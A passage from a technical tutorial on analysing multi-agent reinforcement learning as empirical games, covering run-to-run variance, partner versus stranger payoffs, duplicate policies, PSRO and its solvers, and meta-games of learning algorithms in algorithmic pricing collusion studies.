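With five runs, using ten times as many episodes lowers the standard error by only 0.0004, while spreading the original 5,000 episodes over 50 runs cuts it by two thirds. Five runs also give only a rough estimate of σ_run, so the 95% interval is wider than the usual two standard errors on each side. Here it would be about ±0.62.

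Randomness in the test episodes sometimes causes more error than differences between training runs. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained two kinds of neural network on a single-agent task, finding a ball on a small grid, and retested each of the 60 trained agents three times. About ten seeds per network would be enough to detect a difference of 10 percentage points in final success. For a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task, 76% of the variance came from the randomness of the test episodes, and detecting the same difference would take about a hundred seeds. Classifying a game as a prisoner's dilemma is also a yes-or-no verdict, which is another reason to report greed and fear as numbers.

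A few runs can also give a false impression of how much runs vary. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports results for up to 20 seeds. On average, its confidence interval narrowed from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, however, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

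### Match-ups that share a policy

Five cooperators and five defectors form 25 pairs, but these are not 25 independent observations. A cooperator that is unusually easy to exploit affects the result in five of them. Suppose differences between cooperators and differences between defectors each add a standard deviation of 0.5 to a payoff, and ignore the noise from episodes. The standard error of the average over all 25 pairs is

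√(0.25/5 + 0.25/5) = 0.32

An analyst who treated the pairs as independent would get √(0.5/25) = 0.14, less than half the true figure.

The errors in different cells are related as well. A cooperator that leaves many apples for others raises both R and T, so part of its effect cancels out of greed, T − R. A bootstrap over whole runs takes account of these links. Li and Wellman used one for their negotiation game:

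1. Train each algorithm from several seeds and simulate every pair of the resulting policies.
2. For each algorithm, draw as many runs as it has, putting each back before the next draw. A run drawn twice counts twice in all its match-ups.
3. Average the stored payoffs over the drawn runs to form a new table.
4. Calculate the regret, ranking or other result from that table, then repeat from step 2.

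The analysis used ten seeds per algorithm, 20,000 simulations per pair of policies, and a million sampled tables. Drawing the tables takes little compute because it requires no new training or simulation.

With five runs, this bootstrap underestimates the standard error of a simple average by about 11%. It also misses any behaviour that no run learned. If each run has a 10% chance of producing a reciprocator, five runs will produce none 59% of the time, and 20 runs will produce none 12% of the time. Removing the reciprocator from the three-policy table removes its only cooperative equilibrium.

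### Choosing a policy or choosing an algorithm

Suppose one algorithm produces cooperators that earn 3 from each other, and five runs of a second algorithm produce defectors that earn 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1 against those cooperators. The defectors earn 2.8 on average, so a player who switches to the second algorithm can expect to lose 0.2. But a player who can choose among the trained policies gains 1 by picking a defector that earns 4. Greed, the incentive to defect against a cooperator, is therefore present only when players choose policies rather than algorithms.

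Li and Wellman study the second kind of game, treating each algorithm as a random choice among the policies it could produce, one for each seed. *TANDEM* (2026), a paper on training teams of agents, makes the narrower kind of claim. It compares one trained policy per method over 100 new episodes and states that the comparison holds only for those policies.

Analysts can estimate the difference between two algorithms more precisely by using the same seeds for both. With n seeds, pairing reduces the variance of the estimated difference by (2/n) × the covariance between the two results. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested this with 22 seeds in an economic simulation, comparing learned tax policies with and without a basic income. The basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% interval for the reduction ran from 0.027 to 0.052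 with paired seeds, but from −0.018 to 0.097 when Sharma treated the runs as independent. Pairing increases the variance if the seeds that help one algorithm tend to hurt the other, since the covariance is then negative.

### Partners and strangers

Agents that train together can develop habits that work only with each other. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a test for this, called joint-policy correlation. They trained pairs of agents several times, changing only the seed, and then played the first agent from every run with the second agent from every run for 100 episodes. The test compares the average total reward of partners from the same run with that of strangers from different runs:

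loss = (partners' average − strangers' average) / partners' average

| Environment | Partners | Strangers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, first map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% |
| Laser tag, second map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 61% |
| Laser tag, third map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% |
| Gathering without the beam's effects | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfinding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

In laser tag, an agent scores a point by hitting the other twice; the target is then moved elsewhere but loses no points. The paper reports a loss of 62.5% for the second map, although its averages give 61%. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that the last two environments show almost no loss because they require no coordination. For games with unequal roles or more than two players, they calculate the loss separately for each player. Five runs of a five-player game yield 3,125 possible groups, only five of which trained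 together, so the analyst would usually test a sample of the rest.

More recent evidence comes from pricing, a mixed-motive game in which two sellers earn more if both keep prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the other. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, found that agents that had learned to keep prices high together returned to competitive prices when they met rivals from other training runs. They attribute this to overfitting, because each agent had adapted too closely to one rival. In some settings, agents that could react only to their own last price kept prices high with rivals from other runs, because they had learned simpler patterns.

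Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test with 1,024 trained pairs. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, partners' prices averaged 0.669 and strangers' prices averaged 0.134. The partners' high prices were not equilibria either, because in all but one pair at least one agent could have earned more with a different policy. The best such policy raised profit by 17.5% on average.

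Such losses matter for the payoff matrix because cooperators and defectors often come from different runs, in which case S and T are payoffs between strangers. If R comes from cooperators that trained together, greed mixes the effect of defecting with the effect of meeting a stranger. Suppose cooperators earn 3 with their training partners but 1.5 with other cooperators, while T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. The matrix is a stag hunt with R = 3 and a prisoner's dilemma with R = 1.5. The second matrix applies if the agents' owners train them separately.

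Averages over seeds can accidentally mix match-ups between partners with match-ups between strangers. With ten runs of an algorithm, a tenth of its match-ups against itself are between partners, and in bootstrap tables the share rises to 19% on average. In laser tag's first map, a 19% share would raise the strangers' average from 20.0 to about 22.0. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* avoids the problem by drawing again whenever two sampled policies are identical or trained together.

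Agents do not always do better with the partners they trained with. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested simulated drivers from five seeds and found that they did about as well with agents from other runs as with agents from their own.

### How selection creates or hides a dilemma

Researchers often train several agents and keep the best. If payoffs across runs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of five is on average 0.58 above the mean. If defectors earn as much against cooperators, on average, as cooperators earn from each other, keeping only the best defector therefore creates an apparent greed of 0.58. Keeping only the best group of cooperators raises R instead, which can hide real greed.

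Choosing the best run is reasonable if the agents' users would do the same. The method under study is then "train five and keep the best", so each observation requires five training runs. The best run's score is also likely to include some luck, so the chosen policy needs to be evaluated again on new episodes.

A second kind of selection leaves out the policies between clear cooperation and clear defection. Suppose that against peaceful agents, a peaceful policy earns 3, a mildly aggressive one 4 and a very aggressive one 2. A matrix with only the two extremes shows no greed, although a peaceful player could gain 1 by switching to the mildly aggressive policy.

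*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* trains 1,000 pricing policies for its main experiment and sorts them into thirds, first by how well they do with their training partner and then by how well they do against an opponent that exploits them as much as possible. It samples from three of the resulting groups. This gives distinct types to compare, but the labels are relative, because any set of policies has a bottom third even if all of them behave almost alike.

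Dropping failed runs can also change the game. Suppose that cooperators earn 3 from each other in three runs, but in the other two they exhaust the orchard and earn 0.5. A defector earns 2.5 against any of them. With all five runs, R is 2 and greed is 0.5. If the analyst drops the two failed runs, R rises to 3 and the greed disappears. Dropping failed defectors can create greed instead. In the earlier example with payoffs of 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1, removing the two weak defectors raises T from 2.8 to 4, which produces a greed of 1.

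If a run stops because the computer crashed, the analyst can repeat it with the same seed, since the crash provides no evidence about incentives. But a claim about the algorithm has to include completed runs in which it learned badly, because those are among its results.

### Duplicate policies

When several runs learn the same behaviour, the list contains duplicates. These can change a ranking without adding any new way to play. The table shows each policy's average payoff in the three-policy example after the analyst adds a second copy of one policy:

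| List of opponents | Cooperator | Defector | Reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 2.00 | 2.47 | 2.30 |
| Extra cooperator | 2.25 | 3.10 | 2.475 |
| Extra defector | 1.50 | 2.10 | 1.95 |
| Extra reciprocator | 2.25 | 2.20 | 2.475 |

Adding one more reciprocator to the listed policies moves the reciprocator from second place to first and the defector from first to last. If every starting mix of these policies is equally likely, it also raises the share that leads to cooperation under replicator dynamics from 84% to 98%, simply because more of the mixes contain many reciprocators.

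Marris and colleagues call a rating method clone invariant if, when a copy of a policy is added, the copy gets the same rating as the original and all other ratings stay the same. They also define a stricter property, mixture invariance. If someone adds a policy that chooses at random among existing ones, its rating should be the average of theirs, weighted by the probability of choosing each, and the other ratings should stay the same. Average payoff, used as a rating method, has neither property.

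Nash averaging is guaranteed to be unaffected by duplicate policies in zero-sum games, but not in social dilemmas. It rated all three policies in the three-policy table equally, but when a second reciprocator is added, the equilibrium with the highest entropy consists of one third cooperators and one third of each reciprocator. The defector earns only 2.6 against this mix, while the others still earn 3, so it falls from a tie for first place to last. Deviation ratings avoid this problem, as does the regret of a given profile, which depends on the best available switch and so does not change when a policy is duplicated.

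Ignoring copies of a policy is right only if their number is an accident of how the analyst built the list, rather than a measure of how often training produces that policy. If eight of ten runs of an algorithm produce reciprocators, anyone who meets an agent trained with it should expect a reciprocator about 80% of the time. Li and Wellman's approach keeps this information by counting every run within its algorithm, without giving algorithms with more runs extra weight in the table.

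### Near-copies

Two training runs almost never produce exactly the same policy, so an analyst who wants to merge duplicates has to decide how similar is similar enough. Comparing the networks' parameters is unreliable. As *System Neural Diversity* (2023) points out, a difference in parameters need not produce a difference in behaviour. The alternative is to show both policies the same observations and compare what they would do. *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) uses the average

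d(π₁, π₂) = (1/|O|) Σ W(π₁(o), π₂(o))

where the sum runs over a set O of observations, |O| is their number, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions over actions. This distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Hu, Pu and Ai (2024), in *Measuring Policy Distance for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a model to represent the agents' decisions, and they can adjust it to compare only a chosen aspect of behaviour.

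Whether two policies appear to be the same can depend on the choice of observations. A cooperator and a reciprocator act identically until someone defects. If the other player has just defected in only 5% of the observations, and W is 1 when the two policies choose different actions, their distance is 0.05. An analyst who merged all policies closer than 0.1 would combine them, even though only the reciprocator can make defection unprofitable. Comparing payoffs has the same weakness, because the two policies earn the same in every match-up when the list contains no defector.

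An analyst can make near-copies share weight instead of merging them. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), which deals with human preference data, weights each option by the share of the option space that lies closer to it than to any other option. A near-copy therefore takes most of its weight from the original and little from anything else. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025), which is about combining benchmarks, shows that choosing a weighting rule is difficult, because some rules that sound reasonable give very different weights to two almost identical items.

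*Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) handles degrees of similarity by using many thresholds and averaging the results. Suppose policies A and B are 0.1 apart, C is far from both, and the thresholds range evenly from 0 to 0.2. A and B then share a group at half of the thresholds. If every group gets an equal share, the weights of A, B and C are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 when A and B are together, and 1/3 each when they are apart. A and B average 29% each and C averages 42%, and these averages change smoothly as A and B move closer. None of the three papers is about games, and giving distinct behaviours equal weight does not predict which opponents a player will meet.

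### What to report

The following steps would let a reader see how much a result depends on the runs and on the list:

1. Before training, fix the seeds, the rule for labelling policies and the definition of a failed run. Reveron-Fonseca recorded such a plan in advance and kept the partial output of two interrupted runs before repeating them with the same seeds. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the analyst chose the exclusions after seeing the payoffs.
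2. State whether players choose finished policies or algorithms, because greed can exist in one game and not in the other.
3. Give the number of runs separately from the number of episodes, along with the standard deviation between runs. In *SoK* (2026), a review of deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, 38 of 66 papers did not discuss multiple runs. The review recommends at least five trained policies, and 20 or more for stronger claims. With a between-run standard deviation of 0.5, a standard error of 0.1 takes about 25 runs.
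4. Report payoffs for training partners and strangers separately, and use strangers for R and P if the agents would meet as strangers.
5. Resample whole runs and recalculate greed, fear and regret each time, so that the intervals reflect the policies the match-ups share.
6. Choose policies with one set of episodes and estimate their payoffs with another. *TANDEM* keeps separate pools of random seeds for training, validation and final testing.
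7. Publish the payoffs for every pair of runs, including the excluded ones, and repeat the analysis with failed runs restored and near-copies merged. If one extra reciprocator reverses the ranking, the reader should see both rankings.

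## Adding trained best responses to the table

Repeating an analysis with more seeds, or without near-copies, still tests only the policies that training happened to produce. An analyst can check whether a policy outside the table would do better by training one to do so and adding it.

A new policy gives each player one more alternative. For a fixed profile, it can raise the largest available gain or leave it unchanged, but it can't lower it:

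regret against the list ≤ regret against a longer list ≤ regret in the underlying game

Apart from sampling error, the regret measured in a table is a lower bound on the regret in the full game. For example, adding the policy that defects only in the tenth round raises the regret of mutual reciprocation above zero.

The bound holds for one profile at a time. As policies are added, the table's equilibrium may move to a profile that is further from being an equilibrium of the underlying game. Wellman and colleagues give an example where adding four policies in one order produces equilibria with true regrets of 3, 4, 5 and 0. The fourth policy is the best response to each of the first three, so an analyst who started with the first and added a best response would have reached zero regret in one step.

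### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot and colleagues made this search into a training method in 2017, in the paper that also introduced joint-policy correlation. They called it policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, where an oracle is any procedure that returns a best response:

1. Start with one policy for each player, often one that acts at random.
2. Simulate the profiles that are missing from the table.
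3. Solve the table to get a target mixture for each player, meaning a probability for each of its listed policies.
4. For each player, train a new policy against opponents drawn from the others' target mixtures, with a new draw for every episode.
5. Add the new policies to the list and return to step 2.

The opponents in step 4 do not learn, so each player faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem. Some choices of target reproduce older methods. Training against only the newest policy is iterated best response, training against all earlier policies equally is fictitious play, and training against a Nash equilibrium of the table is the double oracle method.

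If the loop targets a Nash equilibrium and computes exact best responses, it can stop when no player's new policy earns more than that player's current mixture. The mixtures then form an equilibrium of the underlying game. The loop may have to add every policy in the game to reach that equilibrium, as it does with the three moves in rock-paper-scissors.

The loop searches for profitable switches that the analyst did not think of, which a table made after training does not do. Wellman and colleagues report that reinforcement learning used this way found better strategies than the earlier hand-written ones in several trading games.

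Even one pass can rule out an equilibrium. An analyst with a finished matrix for Gathering could train one new policy against the peaceful agents and another against the aggressive ones. If either earns more than the policy it would replace, the corresponding profile is not an equilibrium, even if a better response exists.

### From a cooperator to a defector

Suppose the loop starts with the unconditional cooperator in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The best response is to defect in every round, for a payoff of 5 per round. An agent that trains against a cooperator never experiences a defection, so its reaction to one is arbitrary. If the agent defects unconditionally, the table becomes the ordinary prisoner's dilemma and the Nash target is all defectors. No policy earns more than 1 per round against a defector, so the loop stops at mutual defection.

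A different solver would not change this. Cooperators and defectors ignore what the other player does, so defecting in every round is the best response to any mixture of the two. Training does not produce the reciprocator because it scores slightly lower against defectors than a defector does. The loop adds policies that do well against the current target, not policies that would make cooperation stable if both players adopted them.

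To find a reciprocator, the loop needs a target that rewards cooperation. Suppose the analyst adds a grudger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the game. It earns the same as a reciprocator against cooperators, defectors and copies of itself. The best response is now either to defect throughout or to reciprocate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, depending on the target:

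| Target mixture | Solver that can select it | Payoff from defecting throughout | Payoff from reciprocating, then defecting in round ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defectors | α-Rank at large α, or Nash | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| One third of each policy | Uniform | 2.47 | 2.43 |
| 4/9 cooperators, 5/9 grudgers | Nash with the highest entropy | 3.00 | 3.20 |
| All grudgers | Nash | 1.40 | 3.20 |

Two of these targets lead back to defection and two lead to a near-reciprocator. Lanctot and colleagues recommend giving every listed policy a minimum share of the target, so that new policies do not adapt too closely to one equilibrium. If the list contains only defectors and grudgers, the near-reciprocator is the better response once grudgers make up more than 1/19 (5.3%) of the target. In their poker experiments, exploration rates of 0.4 and 0.1 worked best for different purposes. With two policies, those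 rates guarantee each policy at least 20% or 5% of the target, so only the higher rate would be sure to lead to the near-reciprocator.

The near-reciprocator does not last either. If the solver always picks the most cooperative equilibrium in the table, each new policy starts defecting one round earlier than the one before. Switching alone gains a player 0.2 per round, but once both have switched, each earns 0.2 less than before either did. Payoffs fall from 3 to 2.8, then 2.6, and so on until both players defect in every round.

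This unravelling depends on a known last round. García and Traulsen's version doesn't have one, so a loop that starts with mutual reciprocation could stop immediately, but one that starts with an unconditional cooperator could still end in mutual defection.

### What the solvers guarantee

In a social dilemma, a Nash solver can lead to an equilibrium with very low payoffs, and with many players a Nash equilibrium is hard to compute even for the table. Fictitious play, the uniform solver, converges in two-player zero-sum games and in games where all players share the same payoff, but not in all general-sum games.

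*A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (Muller, Omidshafiei et al., 2019) uses α-Rank, which gives a unique target for any number of players, and shows that ordinary best responses can then miss the top-ranked policy. In one example, policy X beats each of four others by a tiny margin and gets the entire α-Rank score. The other four beat one another in cycles, sometimes by huge margins. A loop that starts with a certain one of these four adds the other three and then stops without adding X, because a huge win over one opponent is worth more than X's tiny wins over all of them.

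Muller and colleagues therefore replace the best response with a preference-based one, the policy that most often improves on the player's current choice, whatever the size of the improvement. If the loop adds only policies that are not already on the list, it is guaranteed to find at least one complete sink component of the underlying game. In random general-sum games with up to five players and 30 policies each, this method found more of the policies with positive α-Rank scores than ordinary best responses did.

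Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average payoff, so it cannot usually produce preference-based responses. Muller and colleagues identify two kinds of symmetric two-player games in which it can, but neither includes a social dilemma. In one kind, every match has a winner and a loser. In the other, all policies earn the same against copies of themselves, so R would equal P.

In *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021) train policies against a coordinated plan, like the referee's coin toss in chicken. If players must commit before they learn their assignments, each trains one policy against what the plan assigns the others. If they can deviate afterwards, each trains a separate response for each policy the plan might assign it. With exact best responses, the first version converges to a coarse correlated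 equilibrium of the underlying game and the second to a correlated equilibrium, for any payoffs and number of players. Marris and colleagues note that the starting policies limit which equilibria the loop can reach.

A bargaining solver aims for outcomes that are good for everyone. Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, choose the target that maximises the Nash bargaining score, which for two players is

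(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

where uᵢ is player i's expected payoff and dᵢ is what it gets if there is no agreement. They prove that their algorithm approaches the maximum for a given table, provided that any deal beats no deal by some fixed margin. This does not mean that the loop approaches an equilibrium. In the example prisoner's dilemma, with mutual defection as the outcome without agreement, the target is mutual cooperation. The best response is to defect, which is already on the list. The loop has nothing new to add, yet its target has a regret of 2.

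### When training misses a profitable switch

The convergence guarantees assume exact best responses. When training a neural network yields no improvement, either none exists or the training failed, and the table looks the same in both cases.

Smith and Wellman (2024), in *Co-Learning Empirical Games & World Models*, show how much the reward from a trained response can depend on the training method. They trained policies against one fixed opponent in a two-player version of Harvest, using five seeds per method and equal amounts of play in the real game. Standard reinforcement learning averaged 23.0. A method that first practised in a learned model of the game, then used the model to plan its moves, averaged 44.1. Planning without the practice averaged 10.0. If a player's current policy averaged 30 against this opponent, standard training would find no improvement, while the strongest method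 would find a gain of about 14.

Li and colleagues found a similar gap in a negotiation game. Against an opponent trained by self-play, a policy that searched ahead soon reached payoffs that a deep Q-network had not matched after 20,000 episodes.

An analyst can train each best response with several seeds and more than one algorithm, and can test the training method on opponents with known weaknesses. A single profitable deviation disproves a proposed equilibrium, but repeated failures to find one only make the equilibrium more plausible.

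### Stopping and comparing

In practice, analysts stop when the gains fall below a chosen tolerance or when they run out of computing time. The tolerance can determine the result. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a loop that starts with the grudger and uses a tolerance of 0.25 per round stops at once, with payoffs of 3 per round. With a tolerance of 0.1 and exact best responses, it continues to mutual defection, with payoffs of 1.

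The loop also needs to test whether each player can gain from a new policy while the target profile stays the same. Marris and colleagues describe a table with two equilibria. At one, only the second player could gain from a new policy, and at the other, only the first player could. If the loop trains one player at a time and the solver alternates between the equilibria, each player may train only when it has nothing to gain. The loop then adds no policies, even though neither of the table's equilibria is an equilibrium of the underlying game.

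Two versions of the loop are hard to compare because each ends with its own list of policies, and a solution may look stable only against the policies on its own list. Researchers therefore combine the lists and calculate each solution's regret against all the policies. Wellman and colleagues add that the comparison should use the same solver for every list. Otherwise, differences in regret could reflect the choice of solver as well as the quality of the policies.

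Smith and Wellman used a combined list to compare PSRO with Dyna-PSRO, their version with a learned model of the game. They summed the two players' regrets and averaged the result over five seeds. In their simpler version of Harvest, Dyna-PSRO's summed regret reached zero after 3.2 million short stretches of play, while PSRO's was still 5.45 or more after 20 million. In a version with image observations, Dyna-PSRO reached 0.89 after 5.1 million stretches, and PSRO ended at 2.50.

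The zero regret means only that no policy from either method could exploit Dyna-PSRO's solution. Smith and Wellman warn that regret measured against a combined list of policies can be misleading. Low regret is also weak evidence that the agents preserved the orchard, because stripping it may be an equilibrium.

### Payoffs in negotiation games

Marris and colleagues measured payoffs as well as stability in Sheriff, a bargaining game in which a smuggler tries to import contraband and a sheriff can inspect the goods or accept a bribe. They calculated best responses exactly, so the results do not depend on how well a network trained. When players had to commit before learning their assignments, the smuggler received 13.64 and the sheriff 2.0 in the best equilibrium the loop found. When players could deviate after learning their assignments, the smuggler received 0.82 and the sheriff 0 in the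 best equilibrium found. Both results reach the highest total payoff possible for their type of equilibrium, so the difference comes from the ability to commit, not the search.

A solver that always picked the table's coarse correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff also reached an equilibrium of Sheriff, but not the best one. The equilibrium with the highest total payoff in a small table may not lead the solver to the policies needed for a better equilibrium later.

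Li and colleagues tested bargaining solvers in Colored Trails, where two players each propose a trade of coloured chips to a third. They measured how far the results were from the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse. A bargaining solver came closest, and five of the six best solvers were based on bargaining.

They also had people negotiate with trained agents in Deal or No Deal. Two players divide five to seven items, which they value differently, and both get nothing if they fail to agree within ten turns. All the items together are worth 10 to each player. Li and colleagues trained more than 100 agents with PSRO and selected four: two competitive ones, the most cooperative and the fairest. They added a deep Q-network trained by self-play. The 129 participants played 547 games for real money, with these average payoffs:

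| Agent | Human's payoff | Agent's payoff | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairest | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 |
| Most cooperative | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 |
| Self-play network | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 |
| Second competitive agent | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 |
| First competitive agent | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 |

Pairs of humans averaged 6.93 each, and only the fairest agent came close to that average across both sides. The self-play network earned the most for itself, although its 95% interval overlapped with the fairest agent's. Both competitive agents earned less for themselves than the fairest one did, so training for competition did not help even the agent's own side.

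None of the four PSRO agents in the study with people used a bargaining solver, so the study is not evidence for those solvers. The fairest agent and both competitive agents used solvers based on correlated equilibrium, and the most cooperative agent used the uniform solver. The fairest and most cooperative agents shared a search goal, which was to maximise the product of both players' payoffs.

A policy trained for that goal is not a best response in the usual sense. Even if it fails to raise its own payoff, a policy trained only to maximize its own payoff might do so, so measuring regret requires a separate search for selfish responses.

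PSRO can also make agents less dependent on their training partners. Lanctot and colleagues tested a faster approximation of PSRO that trains several levels of policies in parallel. On the first laser-tag map, the average total reward of agents from different runs rose from 20.0 with independent training to 26.6, while the average for training partners fell from 30.4 to 28.2. But in Gathering without the beam's effects, the average for agents from different runs fell from 146.9 to 138.7.

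### Doing without the full table

Extending the table takes more simulation each time the loop repeats. In a two-player game with k policies per player, adding one policy for each player creates 2k + 1 new profiles to simulate. Sharma, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Evolutionary Meta-Solver (GEMS)*, avoid filling in the table. They also use a single neural network that turns short numerical codes into policies, instead of storing a separate network for each policy.

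GEMS estimates a policy's payoff against the current mixture by drawing opponents from the mixture and averaging the results. It then increases the shares of the policies that do well, using a method related to replicator dynamics. Finally, it tests candidate codes, adds a promising one and trains the network to play the new policy better. Sharma and colleagues report that GEMS was up to six times faster than PSRO, used 1.3 times less memory and earned higher rewards. They describe the method mainly for two-player zero-sum games and extend it to general-sum games in an appendix.

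Their exploitability formula counts the gain from switching only to policies already in the current set, so it measures regret only in the restricted game.

In a social dilemma, skipping the table also leaves some payoffs poorly estimated. If defectors make up 99% of the mixture, a reciprocator meets another reciprocator in at most 1% of the sampled games, so the estimates contain little information about the payoff of 3 that two reciprocators would earn. An analyst who wants R, P, S and T has to simulate the match-ups that produce them separately.

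Three variants were published in 2026. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* aims to reduce the amount of simulated play. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* covers only games in which the players have no common interest. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, language models write the policies as code, so an analyst could read a policy to see how it would react to a defection it never encountered in training.

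## Games in which players choose a learning algorithm

The policies in the tables so far stay fixed during play. A company might instead deploy an agent that keeps learning, and the agent's payoff would include what it gains or loses while it adapts. Suppose an agent starts as an unconditional defector and needs 100 rounds against a reciprocator to learn to cooperate. In a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, it averages 1.04 per round, the same as a defector. In a 10,000-round game, it averages 2.98, nearly as much as a reciprocator.

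A strategy in this kind of meta-game consists of a learning rule, its settings and its starting policy. The number of rounds is part of the game's definition. Studies differ in what they let the players choose. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), users set the parameters of their own learning agents and may report false parameters instead of their true ones. The meta-game is "manipulation-free" if honest reports form a Nash equilibrium.

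### Choosing a training method

In Li and Wellman's negotiation study, players choose a training algorithm, and the policy it produces stays fixed during play, so players lose no payoff while learning. One negotiator moves first, so each algorithm trains a policy for both seats and every simulation assigns the seats at random. This makes the meta-game symmetric even though the negotiation is asymmetric.

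The same four algorithms had the lowest regret in both versions of the game. Three of them searched ahead during play, with 200 simulations per search. Search lowered the regret of every algorithm that Li and Wellman tested both with and without it. Policy-space response oracles, the method of the previous section, came seventh and tenth out of 17. The payoffs leave out computing costs, so a user who pays for each simulation might prefer an algorithm that does not search.

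### Choosing a learner's settings

Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, count the profits that agents earn while they learn. Two designers each set up a Q-learning agent to price a product. The agent estimates the long-run value of each price, given the rival's last price, and usually picks the price with the highest estimate. After each round, it updates the estimate for the price it used:

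new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (profit + γ × best estimate for the next round − old estimate)

The designer chooses the learning rate, the weight γ on later profits, and the exploration rate, which is how often the agent picks a price at random. Ten values for each setting give 1,000 possible agents and a million pairings. Carissimo and colleagues ran each pairing 40 times for 40,000 rounds.

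The meta-game has one equilibrium, in which both designers choose the same settings, their agents explore in 28% of rounds, and profits are only slightly above the competitive level. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that highly collusive prices require designers to coordinate their settings, which the researchers call orchestration.

The result depends on when the payoffs start to count. When Carissimo and colleagues scored agents only on their final policies, the equilibrium exploration rate rose to 44% and γ rose from 0.22 to 0.99, because exploring no longer reduced their scores. They also conclude that gradually reducing exploration, a common design in earlier studies, is not a best response. But they cannot test that claim with their table, because every agent in it explores at a constant rate.

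### A pricing game with trained agents

In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Yuhong Luo, Daniel Schoepflin and Xintong Wang give sellers agents that have already trained but can keep learning. Two sellers repeatedly choose from 15 prices after seeing both prices from the previous round. Seller 1's share of potential buyers is

e^(4(2 − p₁)) / [e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1]

where p₁ and p₂ are the prices and the 1 represents the option of buying nothing. Profit is this share times the difference between price and cost.

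If each unit costs 1, the competitive price is about 1.47 and earns each seller 0.22 per round. The price that maximises their joint profit is about 1.92 and earns each 0.34. The scale of cooperation described earlier, called the collusion index, is based on these two levels:

collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Collusion costs buyers more than it earns the sellers. At an index of 100%, prices are 31% above the competitive level, and the share of potential buyers who buy nothing rises from 6% to 27%. By the standard formula for this demand model, buyers lose 0.39 per round while the two sellers together gain 0.23. As evidence from real markets, *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

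### From 500 training games to ten strategies

The 1,000 pricing policies described earlier came from 500 training games with different seeds, in which pairs of Q-learning agents played until their policies settled. Luo and colleagues scored each policy by its payoff with its training partner and its payoff against a best response. If there were several best responses, they used the one that gave the policy the lowest payoff.

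A prisoner's dilemma example in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* shows why the second score matters. An unconditional cooperator's long-run payoff falls from 57.8 with its training partner to 11.6 against a best response. A reciprocator gets 60.2 in both cases, because the best response to it is to cooperate.

For the pricing game, Luo and colleagues used these three groups:

| Group | Payoff with training partner | Payoff against a best response |
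|---|---|---|
| Less collusive | Bottom third | Middle third |
| Naive | Top third | Bottom third |
| Robust | Top third | Top third |

They combined each group with a fast, medium or slow learning rate (0.5, 0.05 or 0.005). A tenth strategy started with random values and learned fast. The payoff table came from the following procedure:

1. Draw one policy for each strategy.
2. Play every pairing for 10,000 rounds from random starting prices, and repeat this 100 times.
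3. Draw new policies and repeat the whole process until there are 40 sampled meta-games.

Each pairing therefore has 4,000 runs. If sellers changed prices every 15 minutes, each run would represent about three months. Luo and colleagues report standard errors of around 0.0001 for the average payoffs. If they calculated these as though all 4,000 runs were independent, the standard errors are too small, because the runs come from only 40 draws of policies.

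### Equal costs

When both sellers have a cost of 1, one equilibrium is for both to use the naive, fast-learning strategy. Naive policies are easy to exploit at first, but a high learning rate lets them react. Robust policies tend to do better with a low learning rate, because further learning can undo what makes them robust.

Luo and colleagues report a collusion index of about 70% at this equilibrium and about 50% at the mixed equilibrium that Nash averaging selects. These figures are running averages over 100 rounds, so they describe prices after the agents have adapted. The payoffs that determine the equilibrium cover the whole run and correspond to lower indices of about 50% and 35%, respectively.

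In the pure equilibrium, the best response is also nearly tied with other strategies. Five of the ten strategies earn 0.28, to two decimals, against the naive, fast-learning strategy. Luo and colleagues tested a finer set of learning rates, from 0.3 to 0.7, for the naive and robust groups. The naive strategies dropped out of the equilibrium, although their regret stayed low. The index was around 40%, so some collusion remained under the new equilibrium strategies.

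### Unequal costs, shorter games and lower expectations

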